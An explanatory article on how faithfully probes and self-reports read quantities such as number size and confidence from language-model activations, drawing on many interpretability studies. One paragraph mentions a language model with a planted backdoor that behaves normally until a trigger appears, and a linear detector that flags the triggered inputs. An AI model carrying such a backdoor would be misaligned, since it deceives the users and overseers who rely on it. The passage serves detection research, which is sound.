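# How faithfully interpretability methods read quantities from a language model's internal states

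## What it means to read a quantity from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers try to recover meaningful quantities from them, such as the size of a number in the prompt, the chance that the model's answer is right, or how strongly the network represents an emotion. A readout is any procedure that turns these internal numbers into a quantity, a label or a description. Researchers want readouts to be faithful, but faithfulness covers several properties, and a readout can have some of them without the others.

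### From text to activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, or one or more digits. The model converts each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is an activation. Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 32 layers. In Llama-2-7B, an open model of similar size, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

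Most current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each adds its output to what is already there, so the activation after layer ℓ is a running sum:

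h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that the attention modules and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Something that layer 8 adds can still be present at layer 20, even if no layer in between uses it.

A reading is therefore taken from a particular model, layer and token position, and the choice of each affects the result. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted a separate readout at every layer and plotted the one that did best on validation data. Such work also requires access to the activations, which closed models do not provide. Yuchi and colleagues took readings from seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but could only prompt GPT-4.1, and they leave open whether larger models encode numbers the same way.

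### A linear probe

The simplest common readout is a linear probe, a small model that researchers fit to predict a chosen quantity from activations. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose an activation had only two entries, (3, 2), and the probe had weights (2, −1) and bias 1. The reading would be

2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 + 1 = 5.

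The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Moving the activation along that direction, from (3, 2) to (5, 1), raises the reading from 5 to 10. Moving it at right angles, from (3, 2) to (4, 4), leaves the reading at 5. A probe with a single output on Llama-2-7B therefore responds to one direction and does not respond to the other 4,095 at right angles to it, even if the model uses them.

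Researchers fit a probe's weights to examples with known answers, usually by minimizing the squared differences between the probe's readings and those answers. A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in these examples, so researchers normally score it on held-out data, which are examples not used in the fitting. A quantity's decodability is how well a probe predicts it.

Two scores recur, R² and AUROC. R² is the share of the target's variance that the readings account for, so 1 means perfect readings and 0 means readings no better than always giving the average. AUROC, used for yes-or-no targets, is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses AUROC for whether the model's answer was correct and R² for how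 much confidence the model stated. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, while R² also drops when the order is right but the distances between readings are wrong.

### Five meanings of "faithful"

Someone who asks whether a reading is faithful may be asking any of these:

- Is the reading accurate?
- Does it respond to the target, and not to something that tends to accompany the target?
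- Does it preserve the shape in which the model represents the quantity?
- Does the model use what the probe picked up?
- Does the model's own report agree with the reading?

Yuchi and colleagues fitted probes for the size of a number and found that accuracy depended on which notations the probes were fitted and tested on. Their prompts ask which of two numbers is larger, with one written in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². The probes predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, which rises by one each time the number doubles. For Mistral-7B, a probe fitted on both notations together reached an R² above 0.998 on held-out prompts. Probes fitted on one notation also tracked size closely within that notation, but they did much worse on the other. R² fell to 0.56 when the probe fitted on ordinary notation was tested on scientific notation, and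 to 0.34 when the probe fitted on scientific notation was tested on ordinary notation.

So the single-notation probes were accurate on the notation they were trained on, but they did not read out size in general. Yuchi and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data, which left the weights underdetermined. The probes may have responded to digit count, which grows with the number in ordinary notation, whereas in scientific notation the exponent grows instead. An attribute that a readout responds to unintentionally is called a nuisance. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that may succeed because word frequency is correlated with part of speech. The mixed probe shows that Mistral-7B has one direction that works for both notations, so the narrower probes failed to generalize because of how they were fitted.

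Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw R² has no fixed meaning as a measure of accuracy. A score of 0.6 may be impressive on one dataset, but on another it may only reflect information readily available in the input. Garg proposes placing each score between a floor, which simple inputs reach on their own, and a ceiling, which is the highest score the full input allows.

A probe can miss a quantity if it assumes the wrong shape for how the model represents it. A linear probe treats the quantity as a position along a straight line, an assumption that Barez and colleagues describe as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. For digits, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses a circular probe, which projects the activation onto a plane with two weight vectors and reads the digit from the angle of the projected point. The circle can place 9 next to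 0 instead of at the opposite end of a line. In tests on three-digit arithmetic, linear probes recovered the model's output poorly, though other probes recovered it with high accuracy from deeper layers. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

Good probe scores have misled people most about whether a model uses the information a probe finds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Harding's 2023 criterion that a system represents a property for a task only if it uses information about that property to perform the task. The paper objects to tying representation to single tasks, because a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of them. A probe score cannot establish use, because fitting a probe only involves looking at activations. To test for use, researchers change the activation along the probe's direction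 while the model is running and observe the output. A direction is intervention-faithful if the output then shifts as the true relation predicts.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this test on a probe for the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B. On the examples used to fit it, the probe's R² was about 0.93. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with that of a person born in a different decade, and let the model complete "was born in 19". The predicted decade hardly changed, and its error was the same as with no intervention. The probe's error rose steeply on new names, so testing it on held-out data would have given some warning. Held-out data gave no such warning in their second testbed, a small transformer trained on an artificial process, where the probe predicted held-out cases very well but intervening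 along its direction had just as little effect.

Similar evidence exists for quantities other than birth year. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that correctness and stated confidence can be decoded throughout the network, including at sites where changing the activations has no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many components and ranks them by how closely they align with a probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Removing components that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's answers far more than removing an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe.

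Not everyone needs all five properties. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a planted backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. An alarm mostly needs that separation, so it matters little whether the model uses the direction the detector reads. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour along that direction, or to claim that the quantity explains an answer, does need to know whether the model uses it.

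### When a report departs from the state

The last question on the list involves a second source of evidence, the model's self-report. A self-report is a model's answer, in a number or in words, to a question about its own state, such as "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" It can differ from the internal signal in three ways, which require different remedies.

Loss means that different states give the same report, so a reader can't use the report to tell them apart. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements by Cacioli on instruction-tuned models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, these models gave near-maximum values more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Linear probes on the same items separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8, which is modest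 but clearly above chance.

Rescaling preserves the order of values but not their spacing. Suppose three states have internal strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and a model's reports of them are 1, 2 and 3. The reports rank the states perfectly, but a straight line fitted from reports to strengths has an R² of only 0.82. A reader who takes the reports at face value will think the third state is three times as strong as the first, when it is a hundred times as strong. Rescaling is the mildest of the three distortions because anyone who knows the curve relating strengths to reports can undo it.

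Substitution means that the report follows something other than the quantity in question. The number prompts are an example, although there the model is reporting on the numbers in the prompt and not on itself. When asked which of two numbers was larger, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second, even though probes could recover the right ranking from their activations. Their answers tracked a position in the prompt instead. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the prompt's one worked example, Llama-2-7B's answers switched position to match, and Mistral-7B's did so more weakly.

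Substitution is easy to miss when the substitute correlates with the state. A model that judged a question's difficulty from its wording could give sensible confidence ratings without using any internal signal about its own answer. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Song and colleagues that fits this worry, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. Agreement between report and reading is therefore weaker evidence than it looks until someone changes the state and checks whether the report changes too.

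No report of any kind that a model computes from a state can carry more information about the input than the state does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. For example, the two-entry probe gives the reading 5 for both (3, 2) and (4, 4), and no later calculation on that 5 can recover which activation produced it.

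The same inequality applies one step earlier. Garg credits Pimentel and colleagues (2020) with the observation that no representation carries more information about a target than the input does. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) points out that if we measured what a network has learned by the amount of information in its activations, the raw input would always score at least as well as any layer. Layers can, however, make information easier to extract, which is one reason researchers keep probes simple.

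A model's report can still be more accurate than a probe. The limit applies to everything the model uses to compute the report, and attention lets it draw on the activations of many tokens, while a probe usually gets one vector from one layer. Later layers can also extract information that is present in a state but not encoded linearly. If a stated confidence is more accurate than a linear reading, the probe was probably in the wrong place or had the wrong form.

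## Fitting a readout where the right answer is known: numbers in text

Numbers in text are useful for learning how to fit a readout because anyone can check a reading against the number in the prompt. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted linear probes on addition problems such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They generated 9,000 problems, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits, and kept a tenth for testing. Yuchi and colleagues later applied the method to 11,200 comparisons between ordinary and scientific notation, with numbers of 2 to 9 digits. Both groups had to choose a target, a scale, a token position, a layer, a type of probe and a set of test data, and each choice affects what the score means.

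### Target and scale

On an addition prompt, a probe can predict either input, the sum the model is about to give, or the correct sum. The last two differ whenever the model is wrong, so the probe's labels must use one or the other. Zhu and colleagues used the model's output as the label.

A probe can also target part of a number instead of the whole. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses separate probes for the result digit and the carry in each column of a sum. In 58 + 67, the units column gives 8 + 7 = 15, so the result digit is 5 and the carry to the tens column is 1. Such targets may be closer to how models store numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circular code for each digit, and noted that models' wrong answers often have errors in scattered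 digits instead of being close in value to the right answer.

For whole numbers, both groups predicted log₂ of the number instead of the number itself, because the largest numbers dominate a least-squares fit to raw values. Reading 100 as 200 is an error of 100, while reading a billion 1% too high is an error of 10 million, which counts ten billion times as much once squared. In base-2 logarithms, the first error is 1 and the second is 0.014.

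However, fitting the logarithm makes a high R² easier to reach. Suppose a dataset has equally many numbers of each length from 2 to 9 digits, spread evenly within each length. A readout that used only the digit count, and gave the average logarithm for that length, would have an R² of about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues found that their probes had a high R² at every layer, but that fewer than half of the readings at each layer came within 1% of the true number.

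A probe can also predict a number in stages, starting with its order of magnitude. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes such a probe for the number a model is about to output. Its order-of-magnitude classifier was right more than 90% of the time.

A good fit on a logarithmic scale doesn't show that the model uses one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the overall arrangement of number activations supports a logarithmic code, but cites a study in which linear probes did best when predicting numbers on a linear scale. These findings can both hold, because a curved arrangement can be straight enough over short stretches for a linear probe to succeed.

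### Token position

These models process text from left to right, so an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. Llama-2 splits a long number into single digits, so the whole number is available only from the last digit onward. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 8-digit numbers. At each digit of 12345678 they could read the value so far (12, then 123, and so on), but fewer readings were within 1% of the correct value as the number grew longer.

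The value also remained readable at every later token. Before the second number appeared, a probe for it did about as well as a probe for a random number of the same length. The two inputs in each problem always had the same number of digits, so the second number's length could be inferred from the first. Probing for a random number is a useful control because it shows how much of a score comes from length alone.

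A number may be readable at a position that does not affect the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this in Mistral-7B with activation patching. They changed a problem's first number to 9999, ran the model on it, saved the activation at one layer and token, and inserted that activation into a run on the original problem. Patching the words after the number had almost no effect, even though the number could be read there. Patching the number's own digits changed the answer at layers up to about 14, and patching the last token of the prompt changed it after about layer 20.

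Patching the activation at a single digit gave a more surprising result. In 5678 + 1234, the activation at the digit 7 encodes the partial value 567, and the matching activation in the 9999 run encodes 999. If the model used this partial value, the patch should have turned 5678 into 9998. Instead the answer became 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the patched digit had changed. The probe had found an accurate encoding of the partial value, but the model's addition did not depend on it.

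Yuchi and colleagues read each number's size at that number's last token. They read which number was larger at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed both numbers.

### Layer

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and choose one using validation data, which are examples held out from both the fitting and the final test. Choosing the best of 32 layers on the test data would inflate the score, because some layers do well by luck.

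The information a probe can read changes with depth. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that the readings fell into horizontal bands, one for each digit count, so the probe could tell a four-digit number from a five-digit one but little more. By layer 10 the readings were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisy again. In the models Yuchi and colleagues tested, size could be read accurately after several layers, and the result of the comparison later still. The digits of a sum can become readable very late. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes for these digits on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, stayed close to chance through the early and middle layers, then rose in a single step.

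The layer where a probe scores best may not be the one that matters for the model's answer. Across their seven open models, Yuchi and colleagues found that average probe performance in the first three layers, though still low, correlated strongly with how often the model answered correctly. They speculate that information that only becomes readable in late layers comes too late for the model to use it in comparing the numbers. Seven models is a small sample for a correlation, and the better models may just be better at both.

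A probe does not always need refitting for each layer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that a probe fitted at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked at most other layers, apart from the first and last.

### Type of probe

Zhu and colleagues predicted log-magnitude with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. A small neural network, which can fit curves, did no better, so a linear fit was enough.

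A linear regression can fail to read a digit that another linear probe reads well. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to read the hundreds digit of three-digit sums from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. A linear regression onto the digit did badly at every layer, while a circular probe, a small neural network and a logistic probe all levelled off at around 92% accuracy in the last few layers. The logistic probe is also linear, but it has a separate weight vector for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest score. So the digit was linearly accessible, and the regression failed because it forced the ten digits onto a single line.

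The form of the probe may also explain some of the imprecision that Zhu and colleagues found. Štefánik and colleagues used probes built from waves of different frequencies to recover whole numbers from 0 to 999, and got the exact number more than 80% of the time at nearly every layer of six models. The two studies used different models and ranges of numbers, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a model encodes numbers imprecisely just because a linear probe reads them imprecisely.

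### Test data

Yuchi and colleagues report an R² above 0.998 for Mistral-7B on held-out prompts with the same wording as the training prompts. When only the notation changed, R² fell to 0.56 or 0.34.

Yuchi and colleagues also fitted and tested probes on numbers in scientific papers, with 4,000 numbers for training and 500 each for validation and testing. They measured precision by the median relative error, 2^m − 1, where m is the median distance between the reading and the true number in log₂ units. For Mistral-7B, this error was about 2.3% on the synthetic prompts and 19.06% on the papers, where R² was 0.51. Half of the readings on papers were within about 19% of the true number, but others were far enough off to leave about half of the variance unexplained. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% to overfitting to a very specific prompt format. They suggest that numbers in papers play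 many roles, which the model may encode in different parts of its activation space. For instance, a temperature and a p-value might not share one direction for size.

Štefánik and colleagues fitted some probes to Llama 3.2 1B on natural text, including recipes, medical codes and word problems, and others on synthetic arithmetic expressions. The probes fitted on natural text also worked on synthetic expressions, but those fitted on synthetic expressions did not work on natural text. They kept the test numbers out of the training set, so a probe could not score well by memorizing particular numbers.

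### Why an excellent fit can still misorder two numbers

The base-2 logarithms of 580 and 570 are about 9.180 and 9.155, a difference of 0.025. A relative error of 2.3% is 0.033 on the same scale, so the typical error of a single reading is larger than the gap between the two numbers. If the errors on the two readings were independent and followed a bell curve, the probe would put 580 above 570 only about 64% of the time.

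For numbers of 2 to 9 digits, most of the variance comes from differences between numbers in the tens and numbers in the hundreds of millions, so a probe can have a very high R² without being able to tell neighbouring numbers apart. An R² of 0.998 still allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.34 in log₂ units, a factor of roughly 1.27.

The ordering was less accurate than the bell-curve estimate. Yuchi and colleagues ranked each pair by comparing the two probe readings, and across their models this was no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than 0.2 in log₂ units, or about 15%. That test used a version of the data with decimals, and a median error of 2.3% doesn't limit how large the errors above it can be.

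Yuchi and colleagues also trained a logistic probe to predict directly, from the activation at the end of the prompt, whether the first number was larger. This probe also lost accuracy on close pairs, but it was generally more accurate than comparing two separate readings, by a wide margin in four of the seven models. A regression probe for log₂(a/b), the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers, also did better than subtracting one reading from the other. They infer that the four models with the strongest classifiers had carried out the comparison internally. If they are right, the end-of-prompt activation contains a result that the two separate size readings are too noisy to reproduce.

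### Do the models "know more than they can say"?

Yuchi and colleagues then compared the classifier with the models' own answers. They gave each model one worked example and then a new pair to compare. The table shows percent accuracy on 1,600 held-out problems, where chance is about 50%. The average for the probes is calculated from their seven scores.

| Model | Answer after one example | Classifier probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
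|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| Average | 57.33 | 96.44 | 91.61 | 94.83 |

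In Yuchi and colleagues' paper, the probes scored between 93.5% and 98.9% before any fine-tuning, but the models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached 94.19%.

However, the probe had an advantage because it was fitted to 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model got one example. The two also worked from different prompts, because Yuchi and colleagues left the worked example out when they collected activations for the probes. The example misled Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which mostly copied the position of its correct answer. Every model improved when given up to five examples in which the correct answer alternated between first and second place. The position bias disappeared in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B but persisted in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Even then, the small models stayed near chance on pairs within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini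 got 75% to 85% of those pairs right.

When both numbers were in the same notation, though, the models compared them with 100% accuracy, so unfamiliarity with the task can't be the whole explanation. Something about mixing notations made the comparison harder.

Training the models further (fine-tuning) on the same 8,000 problems makes the comparison fairer. It raised the average accuracy of their answers from 57.33% to 91.61%, less than five points below the probes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers became more accurate than its probe. Most of the original gap therefore came from comparing trained probes with models that had not been fine-tuned on the problems.

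How to interpret this depends on what fine-tuning did. Yuchi and colleagues added small trainable updates to two of the matrices in each attention module and left the rest of the model unchanged. Attention moves information between tokens, so training may have taught the model to route an already available comparison to the output. But the updates could also have taught the model a better way to compare, and the final accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

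In a further condition they trained a probe together with the model and added the probe's error to the training objective:

total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The probe was attached about 90% of the way up the network, and its loss pushed the activations there to separate the two answers more clearly. Average accuracy rose to 94.83%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved by 11 points and Llama-2-7B by 0.12 points (two problems out of 1,600), while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.63 points. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe loss gives the model a second training signal about which number is larger. A similar loss for reading each number's size brought no improvement, which they suggest may be because the size readings were already very accurate.

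The experiments show that, in seven open models, someone with labelled examples can extract the comparison from one activation much more reliably than by asking the model once. The experiments don't show what the models use when they answer, and Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They did not change activations during inference to test whether the answers would change accordingly.

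Zhu and colleagues had tried such changes on sums in Mistral-7B, with mixed results. While the model wrote its answer, they added a fixed amount of the direction from the probe for the model's own output to the activations at layers 14 to 19. The model gave a larger number in 73% of cases, far more often than when they scaled up the activation itself as a control. But any larger number counted as a success, such as 12515 for 2936 + 3519, which is 6455. When they calculated the exact shift that should move the probe's reading to a chosen value, the model still gave its original answer. The direction therefore influenced the size of the output but was not intervention-faithful.

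A related task shows how a model might have size information and still answer without using it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two measurements was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct method is to convert both to one unit and compare them. To test whether this explained Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences on metric lengths, the study predicted how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. The true difference in length gave an R² of 0.690 over all examples but only 0.022 on close pairs, those within a factor of about 1.6. Two crude cues used together, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, gave 0.817 and 0.763 on the same two sets. The cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, and the model's errors were concentrated in pairs like this.

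Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's activations. The answer changed as predicted more often when they replaced the parts aligned with the difference between numerals and the difference between units than when they replaced the parts aligned with the two lengths on a common scale. Replacing the common-scale parts still worked better than chance, so the activations contained that information to some degree. This experiment concerned units rather than notations, and Yuchi and colleagues did not test Qwen3-4B-Base, the model behind these figures. Still, a model that relied on such cues could do badly on close pairs while a probe on its activations did well.

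### Tracing arithmetic errors

If a probe can read the correct answer while the model gives a wrong one, researchers can look for where the answer was lost. Sun and colleagues did this for addition in Gemma 2 2B. The model got only about 1% of three-digit sums wrong, so they built a set of 800 problems that it got wrong much more often. At the equals sign, their better probes recovered the hundreds digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time in the last layers, whether or not the model's answer was right.

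A probe could get the correct sum by doing the addition itself, if it can find both inputs in the activation. Sun and colleagues therefore tested layer 5, where they could read the individual digits of the inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum did not work at that layer, which is evidence against the probes adding the inputs. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret the late activations as holding partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe denoises.

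Sun and colleagues also trained detectors to predict whether the model's answer was right, and most were over 90% accurate on balanced data. But at the model's normal error rate, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums would raise about five false alarms for every real error. On word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation, detectors trained on plain sums were still about 85% accurate. They used one of these detectors to flag steps and asked the model to redo them. The detector flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. With the best prompts, the model corrected 11.8% of the errors and still got all 22 correct steps right.

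Štefánik and colleagues used probes to track arithmetic results through the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The model got 99.8% of subtractions, 90.4% of multiplications and 5.9% of divisions right. When it was wrong, a probe on at least one layer gave the correct result for 56.8% of subtractions, 26.3% of multiplications and 94.4% of divisions. The subtraction figure is based on very few errors, and counting a success at any layer gives the probes many chances to find the correct result. In 26.1% of the multiplications that the model got right, no layer's probe found the answer.

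The layer-by-layer readings also showed where correct results disappeared. In division, the fifth layer turned a correct reading into a wrong one in more than 10% of all cases. Štefánik and colleagues tried removing suspect layers, one at a time. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, but removing either of two other layers did not help. For division, each of the three removals cut errors, by between 27% and 64%. They caution that correct readings in the lower layers were very rare, which limits how widely the method applies. In a separate test on three models, they moved activations towards a pattern that their probes read as the correct answer, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This is evidence that the models respond to the patterns the probes detect, but the method can only repair an error if someone already knows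 the right answer.

Some errors may begin before the first layer. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) links some arithmetic mistakes to imprecise starting vectors for number tokens, and reports better accuracy after adjusting those vectors to fit the model's general pattern. Other errors look like faulty carries. In *The Shape of Addition*, 657 of Qwen3-4B's 705 errors were off by one, which is what a missing or extra carry would produce in a digit.

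Extending this work from single sums to longer reasoning has given conflicting results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.955 for a logistic probe that separates correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-3B. The same kind of probe scored between 0.54 and 0.55, barely above chance, when moved to commonsense questions. Finding the step where a solution went wrong is harder than detecting that the solution is wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes for locating that step both scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

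## Judging what a probe's score shows

Without the length rule as a baseline, nobody could tell whether the two probes for locating reasoning failures did well. Every probe score needs a baseline, such as the score a probe can reach on random labels or from the input text alone.

### Random labels as a baseline

Researchers worried early on that a probe with many adjustable weights might learn a task by itself, even if the model had computed nothing relevant to it. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. As Noël (2026) summarises in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, researchers randomise the labels, score the probe on both the real and random labels, and report the difference as the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 0.95 on real labels and 0.90 on random ones has a selectivity of only 0.05, so most of its score could come from memorising.

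A control with random labels works only if the labels have some regularity. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out data. If every occurrence of a word gets the same random label, a probe can beat chance by memorising each word's label, and the control measures how much the probe can memorise.

High selectivity doesn't show where the information came from. A size probe that only counted digits would still have high selectivity, because digit count correlates with size but not with random labels.

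### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg compares each score with what the input itself makes possible. The method starts from a target T, the full input I that the model received, and a restricted input O, which is a simple part or summary of I. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O:

floor = 1 − (average variance left in T once O is known) / (variance of T)

The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and a probe's result becomes a share of it:

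share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The data-processing inequality implies that no probe can score above the true ceiling, but a probe can score below the floor because the model may have discarded some of the information in O.

Garg tested the method on small transformers, with about 3,000 to 794,000 parameters, trained on artificial meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines several studies of one effect into a single estimate. For each of 32 studies, the transformer received the result and its sampling variance, which measures the chance error in that result. The true effect also varied between studies, and the transformer had to infer the amount of this variation, called the heterogeneity, from the scatter of the results. The best weight for a study is 1 / (sampling variance + heterogeneity), and the probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O consisted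 of only the sampling variances.

Garg generated the data from known formulas and could therefore calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For the largest transformer, the probe's R² was 0.64 on data like the training data. Garg then shifted the data so that sampling variance, not heterogeneity, was usually the larger source of uncertainty, and R² fell to 0.40. The shares were:

- original data: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78
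- shifted data: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The raw score fell by more than a third, while the share rose slightly, by an amount within the variation between Garg's five training runs. The raw score fell because the data had become less informative, but someone who saw only the raw scores might have concluded that the transformer's representation had broken down.

Headroom shrinks when the floor rises or the ceiling falls. The floor rises when the target depends less on the hidden quantity. For example, if the sampling variances are very large, heterogeneity barely changes the weights, so O nearly determines the target. The ceiling falls when the hidden quantity becomes harder to infer from the input. Here the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so most of the loss occurred because heterogeneity was harder to infer from the study results.

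The transformer's squared error rose twelvefold under the shift, so a stable share doesn't mean that the model performed well. On the original data, its error was 3% higher than that of an ideal estimator that knew the true heterogeneity. On the shifted data, it was about twice the estimator's. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing the heterogeneity, so it is unclear how much of the increase was avoidable.

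The share also depends on which predictors set the ceiling. When Garg used only linear predictors throughout, the ceiling on the original data dropped to 0.63 and the share rose to 0.95. A reader therefore needs to know whether "100%" means everything the input determines or everything a linear fit can get from it.

The method makes high scores on number probes easier to judge. In the earlier example of numbers with 2 to 9 digits, digit count alone gives an R² of about 0.988. With that as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, a probe that scores 0.990 recovers about a sixth of the headroom, and one that scores 0.998 recovers about five sixths. The headroom is so small, however, that a slight error in the floor changes these shares a lot.

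For real language models, researchers usually have to estimate both limits by fitting several kinds of predictor to O and to I. If either estimate is too low, the share comes out too high.

### Published probes compared with the text alone

Garg computed floors for four influential probing studies, using predictors given only a surface description of the input. For text, the description consisted of counts of short character strings, sometimes with counts of words and word pairs. Such counts can in principle contain as much information as the text itself, so these floors measure what a predictor can learn from them using only the probe's training data. The headroom is what the model adds from its own training or computation. The shares are approximate because Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive share, and because a better text predictor could raise the floor.

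The geography study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), is the closest to the number probes because its targets are continuous. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 news headlines and the names of places, people and works, then fitted linear probes to the last-token activation to predict coordinates or dates. The table compares their R² values with Garg's floors, which use only the spelling of the name or headline.

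| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe R², Llama-2-7B | Probe R², Llama-2-70B | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
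| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone predicts location fairly well, partly because some names contain other place names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For world and US places, spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the probes' raw R². The probes still recover 63% to 77% of the variation in location that spelling doesn't explain, which is good evidence that Llama-2's activations contain geographical information beyond the names.

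For New York City, the 70B model's score lies inside the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the 7B model's score lies below it, so neither is clearly above the floor. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model did best on New York City and suggested that larger models may form spatial models of a city. Garg points out that larger models may instead make better use of borough names and numbers in the text. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on boroughs left out of the training data, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

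The 7B model's probes have an R² of 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but they recover 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment. The entertainment floor may be low because no creator appears in both the training and test sets, so a predictor can't reuse spelling cues from one creator's titles.

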